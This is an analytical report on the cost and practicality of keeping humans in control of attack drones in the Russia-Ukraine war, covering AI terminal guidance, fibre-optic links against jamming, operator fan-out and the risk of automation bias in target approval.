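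The CSIS figure also dates from early in Ukraine's use of AI-enhanced drones. Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them in 2024, about half a per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Success rates can fall once the enemy adapts. Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving* describes a "long and steep decline" in the effectiveness of one Ukrainian long-range drone after it first surprised Russian air defences in late 2024. Terminal guidance could also become less effective as Russian troops learn to disguise their vehicles, or it could improve with better software.

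| Figure | Value | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a radio-controlled FPV sortie | about $500 | Unit member (Jajcay) |
| Success, one team's record | 43% | Unit member (Jajcay) |
| Success, both armies | 20–40% | Unit commander (Ukrinform) |
| Success, most missions | 10–15% | Operators, through outside researchers (CSIS) |
| Success, highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | Operators, through outside researchers (CSIS) |
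| Price of a terminal guidance module | $50–100 | Maker, through outside researchers (CSIS) |
| Success with terminal guidance | 70–80% | Military and makers, through outside researchers (CSIS) |
| Effect of pixel lock while the video works | large reduction against most targets | Unit officer, through an outside researcher (Watling) |

### Two worked cases

Both cases below use a $400 drone, near the bottom of the price range, and add a guidance module at $50, the lowest price its maker gives. They leave out crew costs for now and count every success as a destroyed target. The favourable case uses the middle of each CSIS range. The cautious case uses a 30 per cent success rate, the middle of Brovdi's range, and assumes that guidance raises it to an illustrative 45 per cent.

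| Case | Flown by hand | With terminal guidance | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | $400 at 15%: about $2,670 | $450 at 75%: $600 | 78% |
| Cautious | $400 at 30%: about $1,330 | $450 at 45%: $1,000 | 25% |

With the invented crew cost of $150 per sortie, the favourable figures become about $3,670 and $800, and the cautious ones about $1,830 and $1,330.

Jajcay's record is closer to the cautious case. With a $50 module and the best possible result against jamming and interference, the team's cost per hit would have fallen by about 30 per cent, from about $1,160 to $810. A less skilled team under heavier jamming would have more to gain.

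The module can pay for itself with a modest improvement in the success rate. At $50, it adds an eighth to the price of a $400 drone, so it saves money if the success rate rises by more than an eighth, for example from 30 per cent to 34. If the module cost $100, the rate would have to rise from 30 per cent to more than 37.5. Even if the CSIS figures are badly exaggerated, terminal guidance is probably worth buying for most radio-controlled drones that fly into jamming.

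### What choosing the target would add

All of these savings come from automating the last stretch to a target that a person has already chosen, so they don't show what an army would gain by automating the choice too.

A drone that selects its own target still has to steer to it, presumably using much the same software as terminal guidance. Autonomous selection can therefore help a drone that loses its link before the pilot has locked on, but not one that would miss after locking on. In the favourable case, terminal guidance alone already saves about $2,070 per target. Autonomous selection could save at most another $150, because even a $450 drone that never failed would cost $450 per target.

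The cautious case leaves more room for improvement. Suppose its 45 per cent success rate combines a 60 per cent chance that the pilot locks on to a target with a 75 per cent chance that the drone then destroys it. If software that finds targets by itself raised the chance of locking on to 80 per cent, the overall success rate would rise to 60 per cent and the cost per target destroyed would fall from $1,000 to $750. But if the software needed a better camera and computer that added $150 to the cost of each drone, the cost per target would return to $1,000.

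The extra $150 is a guess, but better sensors do raise a drone's price. Jajcay reports that drones with night vision cost twice as much as the basic model. A drone programmer in Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press that detection quickly becomes unreliable when a target is only a few pixels across. Good optics are therefore important, and good thermal sensors are expensive. Expensive parts are hard to justify when the pilot loses the drone every time.

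There are other ways to rescue a drone that loses its link early. Some FPV drones have a cruise-control mode that holds their height, speed and direction through a jammed area, so the pilot can take over again on the far side. Fibre-optic drones avoid the problem altogether, and *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that they now make up 70 per cent of the drones the National Guard uses. A fair comparison sets autonomous selection against the best of these alternatives, which reduces its advantage further.

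There is little direct evidence of how well drones choose their own targets, and neither army seems to have published a success rate. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in combat trials, drones using AI often missed things that good pilots spotted, even though the software had trained on plenty of footage of Russian tanks. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, said that its model identified Russian targets with over 80 per cent certainty and that the next version would match the best pilots. But Hipp sells the model, and its certainty is not the same as how often it is right.

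*Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with soldiers and developers, concludes that the practical gains from AI came from reducing people's workload and reaction time, not from pursuing full autonomy. This fits the calculation above, although it describes what the technology could do by early 2026 and is a weaker guide to what it will do later.

The bigger saving might come from needing fewer operators. "Walrus", who also develops drones for the National Guard, expects that one person could control strikes on several targets at once. In the cautious case, if the crew that cost $150 per sortie could handle four drones in the same time, it would cost $37.50 per sortie, and each target would cost $250 less. The better target-finding software saved as much before its hardware costs. But crews also have to prepare munitions and repair control systems,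 which software that picks targets won't do. The saving may not require autonomous selection either, since one person might approve targets for several drones that steer themselves.

The weak claim that human control costs something is still plausible, but for FPV drones, having a person choose the target seems to cost much less than having that person steer all the way. The formula also leaves out the harm from wrong strikes, which could easily exceed a saving of a few hundred dollars per target.

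### Where cost-exchange ratios mislead

A $1,000 attack that destroys a $50,000 truck has a favorable cost-exchange ratio of 0.02, but how good the result is depends on what would have happened without the attack.

Most of Jajcay's sorties were against targets already hit by another weapon, often a mortar, whose shells cost less than $100 each. Jajcay estimates that at most one FPV sortie in ten was the kind of precision strike the drones are meant for. At $500 per sortie, each such strike cost at least $5,000, more than four times the average cost of a hit. An army that credits the drone with the full value of every target will buy too many drones and too few mortars.

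Counting damaged equipment as destroyed causes a similar problem. According to Watling, Ukrainian analysts think drone strikes have destroyed only about half as many Russian artillery pieces as public claims suggest, because crews recover and repair many damaged guns. If so, the cost per gun destroyed is about twice what those claims imply.

Ignoring what an attack prevents causes errors in the other direction. Watling reports that Ukrainian reconnaissance detected only 23 Russian tanks within 70 kilometres of the front between 1 and 24 August 2025, compared with 470 on the southern part of the front alone in May 2023. Drones are surely not the only reason, and Russia has used more tanks since. But a tank that stays hidden because of drones can't support an attack, even though it isn't counted as a target destroyed.

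The two ways of counting can give very different results for long-range attacks. A RUSI assessment quoted by Euromaidan Press (2025) describes Ukrainian attacks on well-protected targets in Russia, using 100 to 150 drones at $20,000 to $80,000 each. Around ten arrive, at a cost of $200,000 to $1.2 million per arriving drone, and they often do negligible damage. Yet *Precise mass in action*, Plichta's study of Ukraine's long-range drone campaign up to January 2025, found that the campaign imposed severe costs on Russia even though the drones were vulnerable to air defence. According to Watling, one way this can happen is that drones that fail to destroy high-value targets still reveal where the air defences are and use up their interceptors.

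Cost also matters less when an army is limited by something other than money. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army, reports that Ukrainian companies were producing 4.5 million FPV drones a year by 2025, while the armed forces used an average of more than 200,000 drones a month. If those figures are comparable, factories made nearly twice as many drones as the army used, so the limit was probably not the supply of drones but something else, such as crews.

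An army short of crews should be willing to pay much more for a drone that succeeds more often. A $2,000 drone with a 75 per cent success rate costs the same per target destroyed as a $400 drone with a 15 per cent rate, but it needs only a fifth as many sorties. If guidance modules are scarce, however, most crews will have to fly by hand even if the modules are worth their price.

Finally, a side with a good ratio can still run out of money before the enemy runs out of equipment. Suppose one side has $10 billion to spend on drones and the other has $50 billion of equipment, made up of targets worth $3,000 each. At $600 per target, the first side can destroy all of it. At $1,000 per target, it runs out of money after destroying $30 billion worth, three times what it spent, and the enemy still has $20 billion left. The extra $400 per target decides the outcome in this example, but another $7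 billion from allies would let the first side destroy the rest.

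## Keeping the operator connected under jamming

Terminal guidance saves money only when the pilot can choose a target before the link fails. If jamming cuts the link before then, an army can either let the drone choose the target or find a link that withstands jamming. The Russian and Ukrainian armies have tried both, but on the front line they turned first to better links. A well-supplied crew can now fly a drone through heavy jamming within about 20 kilometres of its position, with a person in control until impact, though the price rose steeply in 2026.

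### New frequencies and relay drones

Until 2024 practically every FPV drone flew by radio, and crews answered jamming by changing frequency. TWZ's *Inside Ukraine's Fiber-Optic Drone War*, a May 2025 interview with "Yas", the drone commander of Ukraine's Azov brigade, describes how the Russians would learn to jam the frequencies that carried pilots' commands and quickly spread the method through their army. Ukrainian crews then moved to other frequencies, until the Russians learned to jam those too. The same happened with the video signal. By the time of the interview, state-supplied radio drones usually couldn't work more than five to eight kilometres from the line of contact.

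Changing frequency is cheap, but usable frequencies are limited and crowded with Ukrainian drones, so Yas's unit has to coordinate with neighbouring units. Crews also use relay drones, which pick up the pilot's signal and pass it on from a better position. To attack inside a building, Yas's crews land a relay on the roof and then fly a second drone in. A relay close to the target gives a stronger signal, but it takes an extra drone and some of the crew's time.

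Both methods let the pilot control the whole attack and call it off even in the last second. When jamming defeats them, the pilot loses all that control at once. Yas said that jamming and crowded frequencies could reduce a radio drone's chance of reaching its target to 30 per cent.

### Flying by cable

A fibre-optic drone sends video and receives commands through a glass fibre about as thick as a human hair, which unwinds from a spool on the drone as it flies. The Russian and Ukrainian armies both experimented with these drones in late 2023, according to Kyiv Post's *Price of Chinese Fiber-Optic Cable Doubles as Russia Doubles Down on Drones*. *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* (Sutea, 2026) dates their first large-scale use to August 2024, after Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region. Ukraine fielded its own that December, according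 to the trade publication DroneXL (2026).

Russia was also developing drones with machine vision, and the Institute for the Study of War thinks it built fibre-optic drones in parallel because it didn't want to wait for the software to mature. Russia was the first to counter dense jamming on a large scale, and it did so with drones that still had human pilots. This counts against the claim that jamming forces armies to give up human control. The fibre-optic drones also gave Russia a real advantage. The Kyiv Independent says they helped it recapture Kursk and devastated Ukrainian supply lines along the whole front. According to the Institute for the Study of War, the head of Ukraine's Donetsk region said in August 2025 that Russian drones, particularly fibre-optic ones, controlled all the roads to several Ukrainian-held towns.

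Ukrainian units have had similar results. In NV's *Ukraine’s drone mastery overwhelms Russia’s numerical superiority*, a member of one brigade says that fibre-optic drones force Russian soldiers to walk at least 20 kilometres to the front, and that eight or nine out of ten don't make it. Soldiers tend to overestimate enemy losses, so the true figure is probably lower, but the long walk is itself a serious burden on the Russian army.

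Fibre also gives the pilot better control than a working radio link. Hills and buildings don't interrupt the picture, so a pilot who sees an ambulance pull up beside the truck can still turn the drone away. Some crews land the drone beside a road and wait. Crews often use the Russian Knyaz Vandal this way, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), and its pilot has far more time to judge a target than a radio drone pilot who expects to lose the video at any moment.

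### How common fibre-optic drones are

Estimates of the share of drones controlled by fibre-optic cable vary widely. In Gwara Media (2026), a Ukrainian drone operator says that nine in ten of Russia's attack drones in the Kharkiv region's combat area use it. Ukraine started later and has been catching up.

| Date | Drones counted | Share on fibre | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Azov's drone battalion | under 5% | TWZ |
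| January 2026 | Ukrainian drones, whole front | at most 15% | Ukrainska Pravda |
| May 2026 | Russian attack drones, Kharkiv region | 90% | Gwara Media |
| September 2026 | Ukraine's National Guard | 70% | Vivdych |

The January figure roughly matches deliveries. Ukraine's outgoing defence minister said the armed forces had received 352,000 fibre-optic drones since July 2025. That is about 700,000 a year, or 16 per cent of the 4.5 million FPV drones that Ukrainian companies were making annually.

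The share in the rest of the army is probably lower than the National Guard's 70 per cent, which is up from about a fifth. The Guard includes well-known brigades such as Azov and Khartiia, and Ukrainska Pravda reports that the quality of a unit's fibre-optic drones often depends on how much money the unit can raise. A Khartiia officer said direct state supply met at most about a third of units' demand. Units get the rest through a government-backed marketplace, their own budgets or soldiers' own money.

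### What the cable costs

Yas paid about $1,200 in May 2025 for a fibre-optic drone with a range of 10 kilometres, roughly three times the price of a basic radio drone. The fibre spool weighs more than a kilogram and shifts the drone's centre of gravity, so manufacturers have to rebalance the whole design. Some are working on lighter spools, which would let the drone carry a larger warhead or a stronger battery.

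Most Ukrainian units fly these drones 15 to 25 kilometres, and some are now trying distances near 50. According to Gwara Media, Russian cables grew from 20 or 30 kilometres in 2025 to 50 in 2026. But a crew has to sit some way behind its own front line. If it launches from 10 kilometres back, a 20-kilometre cable reaches at most 10 kilometres into enemy territory.

A cable also creates new ways for a drone to fail. Yas estimated that a fully working drone had about a 50 per cent chance of hitting its target and said that clumsy handling could tear the fibre. DW's *Fiber-optic drones new twist to Russia's war in Ukraine* (2025) reports that the cable can also snag or become visible. In May 2025 a Russian drone brought down a Ukrainian one by cutting its fibre with its rotors. Soldiers can also shoot these drones down like any others.

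Some of these failures come from poor manufacturing. In April 2025 the Ukrainian drone maker Alexey Babenko said that Ukraine's longer-range drones succeeded only 30 per cent of the time at 15 kilometres, while Russia's succeeded 80 per cent of the time at up to 20. Russia buys spools already wound in Chinese factories. Ukrainian companies wind most of theirs on homemade machines, where a single kink ruins the spool and a momentary power cut can ruin a batch. One Ukrainian crew told Ukrainska Pravda that its vehicle made three or four trips under fire to collect drones that turned out to be defective.

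Jamming doesn't seem to be among the problems with fibre-optic drones. *Командир РФ Варяг рассказал о дронах ВСУ* (2026), a report in the Russian state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, includes a Russian air defence commander's claim that electronic warfare has a 50–50 chance of stopping Ukraine's heavy fibre-optic drones. That makes little sense for a drone that receives its commands through optical fibre, but it could be true of drones that still carry a working radio. Yas said that early manufacturers didn't understand the need to switch the radio off, so crews had to do it themselves.

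### The supply of fibre

Ukraine makes no optical fibre, according to 404 Media, and Russia's only factory stopped work after Ukrainian drones hit it in April and May 2025. Both armies now depend on fibre from China, so Ukraine's attacks made Russia a rival buyer, as DroneXL points out. Both also compete for the fibre with companies building data centres for AI.

The Chinese price of optical fibre rose from $2.33 a kilometre in January 2025 to $5.83 a year later, Kyiv Post reports. Militarnyi's *Starlink Becomes Cheaper Than Coil of Fiber Optic Cable for Controlling Drones* describes a rise in early 2026 from $4 or $5 a kilometre to $20 and sometimes $30, which left manufacturers filling old contracts at a loss. In November 2026 the Financial Times put the price at about $30, up from $4 in the spring, according to the Russian state outlet Vesti. The last two reports describe increases of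 similar size but give different dates.

The fibre for a 20-kilometre spool cost about $47 at the January 2025 price. At $30 a kilometre it costs $600, and the fibre for a 50-kilometre spool costs $1,500, more than Yas paid for an entire drone. The price has therefore risen most for the longest cables, which crews need to reach deep behind the enemy's front line.

The Financial Times expects drone makers' demand for optical fibre to reach 146 million kilometres by the end of 2026, up 155 per cent in a year. That implies about 57 million kilometres in 2025, which fits Kyiv Post's estimate that Russia and Ukraine together use 50 to 60 million. Russia also seems to be winning the competition for supplies. 15min's Lithuanian report *Rusija masiškai superka kinišką šviesolaidį dronams ir stumia iš rinkos Ukrainą* describes Russia buying up Chinese fibre and pushing Ukraine out of the market. Ukraine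 is weaker partly because hundreds of companies and middlemen buy fibre separately. A government could fix that by buying centrally, but it would still depend on China's willingness to sell.

Even so, the National Guard was using fibre for most of its drones in September, months after prices began to rise. Either these drones are useful enough to justify paying several times the old price for cable, or the units have no better option.

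### A cable or a guidance module

A cable costs hundreds of dollars and a guidance module about $50, but they solve different problems. Which is cheaper per target depends mainly on how often the pilot of a radio drone can lock on before losing the link. If *L* is that share of sorties, and a locked-on drone destroys its target 75 per cent of the time (as in the cautious case in the previous section), then

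cost per target with terminal guidance = $450 / (0.75 × L)

With Yas's figures, a fibre-optic drone costs $1,200 / 0.5, or $2,400 per target. The module costs the same per target when L is 25 per cent, and less if pilots can lock on more often. At an L of 60 per cent, it costs $1,000 per target.

Higher fibre prices favour the module. Raising the price from $5 to $30 a kilometre adds $250 to the cost of a 10-kilometre drone, which raises the cost per target to $2,900 and lowers the break-even point to about 21 per cent. If Ukrainian makers matched the 80 per cent success rate that Babenko attributes to Russian drones, the break-even point would rise to about 33 per cent. Mass production may also have made the rest of the drone cheaper since 2025.

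*L* depends heavily on where the jammers are. If the target carries a portable jammer, the pilot has probably locked on before coming within its range. But in the summer of 2024, the head of a Ukrainian drone company complained that Russia was placing its jammers along the front line rather than near the targets, according to the Institute for the Study of War. A drone flying over those jammers can lose its link soon after launch, before there is anything to lock on to, in which case a module doesn't help.

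A cable also preserves more human control than a module, because the pilot keeps steering and can still call off the attack. At an L of 60 per cent and current fibre prices, using a cable costs an extra $1,900 per target.

To test the strong claim that forces which keep human control lose, it is better to compare fibre with a drone that selects its own target in places where radio pilots can rarely lock on. The one imagined in the previous section cost $600 and succeeded 60 per cent of the time, or $1,000 per target. If such a drone worked that well under dense jamming, fibre would cost nearly three times as much per target. But fibre succeeds 50 per cent of the time, so it would need only a fifth more sorties. In the Lanchester models, that is a *q* of about 0.83, which a force can offset with 10 to 20 per cent more crews, provided that each crew flies one drone at a time in both cases.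 Keeping human control with fibre therefore takes much more money but few extra crews, which suits an army that is short of trained people and has allies who can pay.

### What has changed since mid-2025

In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War judged that the AI revolution had not arrived and found that neither army was using AI drones at scale. One Ukrainian manufacturer called machine vision "raw" and said it worked better on fixed-wing drones than on the small quadcopters used at the front. The institute expected cheap FPV drones to remain necessary over the following months.

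Terminal guidance then moved into mass production. Litnarovych reports in *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones* that Vyriy, one of Ukraine's largest drone makers, started building FPV drones with The Fourth Law's guidance system in September 2025. According to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, The Fourth Law expected most frontline drones to have similar systems within six to nine months, or by about June 2026. Neither army seems to have published a count of drones with these systems. In the National Guard, at least, most drones were controlled through cables by September, so the forecast was wrong there unless those drones also carry guidance software.

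In *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, Axe (2026) reports that mid-range fixed-wing drones with AI targeting began hitting Russian supply convoys up to about 240 kilometres behind the front in the spring of 2026. Axe thinks AI guidance "largely solved" the jamming problem that had disillusioned Jajcay's team. That claim is too strong for short-range drones, since units would hardly pay $30 a kilometre for fibre if a $50 module had solved the problem.

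By October 2026, Kakissis was reporting for the American broadcaster NPR that both armies used AI-powered drones. That month the Ukrainian news service Radio Svoboda ran a story headlined *Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора* ("Found – struck. Already without an operator", 2026). It quotes a description of software that spots a target from a kilometre away and marks it with a little square, when "you" may not even be able to see it. Despite the headline, someone is evidently still watching the screen, but a person who approves a target they can't make out is relying on the software's judgement.

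LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (October 2026) reports that a Russian drone chose its own target in a deadly July strike on Zaporizhzhia, according to an analysis of the debris. It also describes Ukraine's Khartiia brigade using Bumblebee drones, made by Swift Beat, the company of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. These can recognise a target, lock on and hit it with or without a pilot, even under jamming. The report doesn't show how often Khartiia leaves the choice of target to software, and the drones may still have a pilot on most flights.

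Ukrainian officials are more cautious. The defence ministry's AI centre, which opened in March 2026, supports keeping a human in the loop and doesn't aim for complete autonomy, according to LB.ua's *Питання не в тому як досягти 100 автономності* (2026). 24 Kanal's *Автономність без контролю* (2026) reports that Robert Brovdi, who now commands Ukraine's drone forces, warned in September about losing control of military AI. The same month, УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* concluded that AI could help drones navigate and recognise targets under jamming but could not yet fully replace the operator.

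The institute's judgement was right about 2025, but its description of machine vision as immature is now out of date. The institute distinguished software that carries out set tasks, such as homing in on a target, from AI that selects targets independently, and reserved the word "revolution" for drones that combined the two. The spread of terminal guidance alone doesn't meet that standard. Widespread use of drones like the one that hit Zaporizhzhia would, but there is not yet good evidence of such use.

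### Where jamming still removes the operator

Near the front, a force with enough fibre-optic cable can keep human operators in control of its drones despite jamming. Jamming does make human control impossible for a force that has only radio drones and has to cross a belt of jammers. It could do so again in practice for forces that now rely on fibre if China stopped selling it or the price kept rising.

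The claim is stronger farther behind the front. No cable recorded so far is longer than about 50 kilometres, and ordinary radio doesn't reach that far without relays. The Institute for the Study of War reported in October 2025 that Russia had extended its reach to up to 60 kilometres by using fibre-optic drones as relays for other drones. The cable carries the signal past the jammers near the front, and radio covers the rest. Russia has also used larger drones as motherships that carry smaller ones to targets in the rear.

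Ukraine's long-range drones rely more on software. They navigate by camera and switch from manual guidance to onboard control for the final approach, according to the defence ministry's account in Euromaidan Press (2026). Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* reports that the drones used in the 2025 attack found and struck their targets with AI when they lost the signal. An army has good reason to let software take control in such an attack, because surprise may not work twice, a bomber is worth thousands of drones, and few civilians are near parked bombers.

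Losing the link matters less when the target can't move. A person can choose a fuel depot from satellite photographs days before launch, check what stands next to it and set the coordinates. But without the link, the person can't call off the strike if something changes during the flight.

A lorry on a supply road 100 kilometres behind the front is a harder target, because nobody can pick it out before launch. Satellite internet can keep a person in control even there. Militarnyi reports that a Starlink terminal now costs less than a coil of fibre, and quotes a speaker who jokes that a pilot could fly the drone from a café in Kyiv. A Ukrainian company is also testing remote control of fibre-optic drones over Starlink, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Людей мало, компоненти імпортні* (2026). The pilot would then not need to be near the front, though the cable would still have to start there.

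Satellite links can fail too. A Russian war correspondent quoted by Rossiyskaya Gazeta claims that about 20 new jammers, each covering roughly 20 square kilometres, have cut Ukrainian drones off from Starlink along one major supply road. If the claim is true and Russia can build enough of these jammers, Ukraine will have to either use drones that pick out lorries by themselves on such roads or let more lorries through.

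## How many weapons one person can supervise

A satellite link or an optical fibre preserves human control only if a trained person is at the other end. Both armies are short of trained people, partly because each hunts the other's drone crews. The shortage would matter much less if one person could control several drones at once. In simulators, people have controlled four or five drones while approving the important decisions, but they manage fewer when several drones need a decision in the same minute.

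### Losing and replacing crews

The most alarming figure for crew losses comes from a single remark by Rob Lee, an American military analyst who often visits the front. RFE/RL's *Inside Rubicon, The Elite Russian Drone Unit Wreaking Havoc On Ukraine's Troops* cites him as saying that one unnamed brigade in one location reported losing up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a week. This is good evidence of how bad a week can get, but not of the normal rate of loss.

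Rubicon, the Russian unit that attacked the brigade, grew from about 1,450 people in March 2025 to about 5,000 a year later, with permission to reach 9,000, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026). Ukraine has adopted the same tactic. In January 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said Ukraine was forming units to "hunt exclusively for drone operators", Interfax-Ukraine reports.

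These losses weaken most of what the Ukrainian army does. Fedorov estimates that drones now make 95 per cent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, 2026).

Basic training is short. Richard Drake, a guest contributor to RUSI's *One Operator, Many Platforms* (2026), says it takes three to four weeks to train an operator for traditional remotely piloted weapons, a little less than the five weeks Jajcay gives for Ukrainian pilots. Earlier in the war, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that Ukrainian schools were training operators in under two weeks for less than $1,000. Yet Robert Tollast, in RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* (2026), says that Ukraine trained only 5,000 last year. A four-week course could produce that many with fewer than 400 places, so a lack of schools probably isn't the main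 limit. (The figure may also leave out people whose units trained them.)

It is harder to find people to train. The Cipher Brief reports that when Fedorov took office, 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and two million men were evading mobilisation. Some frontline units had only 30 per cent of their authorised strength.

Russia has more people than Ukraine but is also short of good operators. The Foreign Policy Research Institute reports that Russia planned to expand its drone forces from 87,000 people to 165,000 during 2026 and was missing its monthly recruitment targets. Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, has lowered its standards and takes crews from ordinary units, which weakens those units. Ukraine did the same when it expanded its own elite drone units.

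Most people in a drone unit aren't pilots. According to the institute's breakdown, a full Rubicon detachment has 474 people and 62 drone teams, or nearly eight people for every team. Each team has three to seven members, and the rest of the detachment handles command, repairs, supply and protection. Software that lets a pilot fly more drones saves only some of this labour.

### Moving pilots away from the front

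Ukraine is trying to move its drone pilots out of Rubicon's reach. Fedorov told RBC-Ukraine in July 2025 that the goal was for an operator to control a battlefield drone from any city in the country. He said full autonomy would come later and might be years away.

The first part of this plan is already working for some drones. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine introduces remote control of interceptor drones from thousands of kilometres away* (2026) quotes Fedorov as saying that pilots in Kyiv, Lviv or abroad had shot down targets hundreds and thousands of kilometres away. *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea's highways* (Farrell, 2026) describes the Zozulia, a heavy attack drone that operators can fly by satellite internet from a control room anywhere in Ukraine.

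Remotely piloted drones still need a team on site to launch them. Farrell watched a team in southern Ukraine assemble drones in minutes. Remote control protects the pilot, whose job takes the longest to master, but leaves the launch team exposed.

A distant pilot could also work for more than one launch team. If each flight lasts 15 minutes and a team then needs 45 minutes to prepare the next drone, one pilot could in principle serve four teams in turn, flying every drone by hand and choosing every target. This would raise the number of strikes per pilot without automating any more decisions.

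### The capacity formula

That calculation is an example of the standard formula for how many vehicles one person can control:

vehicles per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Engineers call the number of vehicles one operator can supervise "fan-out" and calculate it as neglect time / interaction time + 1. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring it back up. The fraction is how many other vehicles the operator can attend to before the current one needs help again, and the "+ 1" counts the current one. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) credits the measure to Olsen and Goodrich, who proposed it in 2003.

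A pilot steering an FPV drone by hand can't neglect it at all, so the formula gives one drone. If a drone searches an area by itself for an average of two minutes before finding something the operator needs 30 seconds to check, the formula gives 120/30 + 1, or five drones. If checking properly takes a minute, it gives three.

Even five such drones are too many in practice, because five checks of 30 seconds fill the whole two and a half minutes between one drone's requests and leave the operator no free time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. To stay below that limit, an operator could supervise at most three drones.

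Experiments give similar numbers. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) compared nine studies of people controlling several simulated vehicles or aircraft. Operators could handle four or five vehicles when software helped with navigation and a person approved its proposals for the mission. In studies with more automation, they could handle eight to twelve.

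The highest figure comes from a study in which one person managed 12 Tomahawk cruise missiles. The missiles navigated entirely by themselves, but the operator still had to approve changes to their missions. As with terminal guidance, the gain came from automating the flying, so the figure is not evidence that giving up approval doubles an operator's capacity.

A recent civilian experiment found a similar range. In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six professional drone pilots used a mixed-reality headset to supervise up to 15 drones in simulated building inspections. The pilots kept track of 5 to 10 drones. Beyond that, they mostly waited for something to go wrong and then reacted. Nobody was jamming the drones or trying to hide from them, so wartime numbers would probably be lower.

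### When several drones need a decision at once

The formula assumes that vehicles ask for help one at a time. Suppose four drones each find a target at a random moment during a ten-minute search, and the operator needs one minute to check each target. That is only four minutes of work in ten. But for *n* drones, a search lasting *T* minutes and a check lasting *d* minutes, the chance that no drone has to wait is

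(1 − (n − 1)d/T)ⁿ

With four drones, the chance that none has to wait while the operator deals with another is 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent. With eight, it falls to about 6 per cent.

This gets worse when drones search the same road, because they tend to find the same convoy at the same time. If all four send requests at once, the operator doesn't reach the last one for three minutes. In that time, a lorry going 50 kilometres an hour travels two and a half kilometres. The operator can let the lorry go, check faster, or approve without checking.

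To measure such delays, Cummings and Mitchell trained 12 people, most of them officers or officer cadets, to supervise four simulated drones attacking air defences. Each person did two half-hour sessions, with 7 unexpected changes of plan in the easier one and 13 in the harder one. Three people used each of four versions of the software. The simplest version gave the operator a table of times, while the most automated armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator stopped it within 30 seconds.

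The longest delays came from operators who hadn't noticed that a drone needed them. These lasted 264 seconds on average, compared with 35 seconds for drones waiting in a queue. (The simulation ran faster than real time, so the proportions are more useful than the seconds.) Cummings and Mitchell therefore added waiting time to the formula:

vehicles per operator = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

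In the harder sessions, this cut the estimated capacity by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the software. That would reduce the five drones in the earlier example to about three at best and fewer than two at worst. The cut was smallest for the software that fired unless someone objected, so supervised autonomy eased the problem but didn't remove it. One version that recommended changes to the schedule backfired, because people became so absorbed in perfecting it that they lost track of the drones.

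Three people used each version, so the exact percentages could easily be wrong. The main finding is more believable because it depends only on people sometimes being slow to notice things.

### Reviewing 12,000 targets a week

The weekly number of targets is no reason to give up human approval, although it is often used as one. The best-known example of high volume is Avengers, which makes up to 12,000 identifications a week. If a person needs two minutes to check each one, the work takes 400 hours a week, or ten people working full time. If a proper check takes ten minutes, it takes fifty people. Either number is very small for an army of hundreds of thousands.

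Bursts are harder to handle. If ten full-time reviewers cover every hour of the week, two or three are on duty at any moment. If the software flags 200 targets in ten minutes, perhaps because a large attack has begun, reviewing them at two minutes each takes 400 minutes of work. Forty people could finish that in ten minutes, but three would need more than two hours. To finish in ten minutes, those three could spend only nine seconds on each target.

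Keeping forty reviewers on duty around the clock would take about 170 full-time staff, seventeen times as many as the weekly total requires. A national headquarters could find that many people, but a brigade command post couldn't, and its reviewers would have little to do most of the time.

A military can handle a burst more cheaply by having reviewers look at moving targets first, since a gun dug in under a tree can usually wait an hour. Reviewers in quiet sectors can help busy ones if they share the same system. Many of the 12,000 may be repeat sightings, or equipment that nobody has the ammunition to attack. These methods fail when most of the targets are moving, or when every sector is busy at once.

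### How approval becomes a formality

A reviewer with nine seconds to decide has the same formal authority as before, but is likely to accept whatever the software proposes. Psychologists call the tendency to rely on a machine's recommendation without checking it "automation bias."

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe an experiment by Dunlap (2006) in which operators supervised four, six or eight simulated combat drones. The drones proposed plans, and the operator could accept, reject or replace them. Because the proposals were usually right, operators got used to accepting them, and under the higher levels of automation the drones attacked more things that weren't targets. Dunlap's final design allowed four drones per operator. The review doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the increase, so the experiment shows that the effect can occur but not how common it is.

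The same review describes how American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the invasion of Iraq, killing three people. The operators had confusing displays, too little training, and about 15 seconds to veto the system's decision. Automation bias was probably only part of the cause, since even a well-trained person might have failed with wrong information and so little time.

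Requiring a person to approve the software's proposals seems to help a little. In experiments by Ruff and colleagues with up to four drones, people performed better and understood the situation better when they had to approve proposals than when they could only veto them. But approval creates more work, which can overload the operator.

The most serious reports come from Gaza, where an Israeli system called Lavender generated lists of people to attack. According to an investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, summarised in an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, junior operators were under extreme pressure to strike quickly and approved targets they had no time to verify. One officer told +972 of spending about 20 seconds on each target. At that speed one person could get through the burst of 200 in a little over an hour, but 20 seconds isn't long enough to read the evidence for a target.

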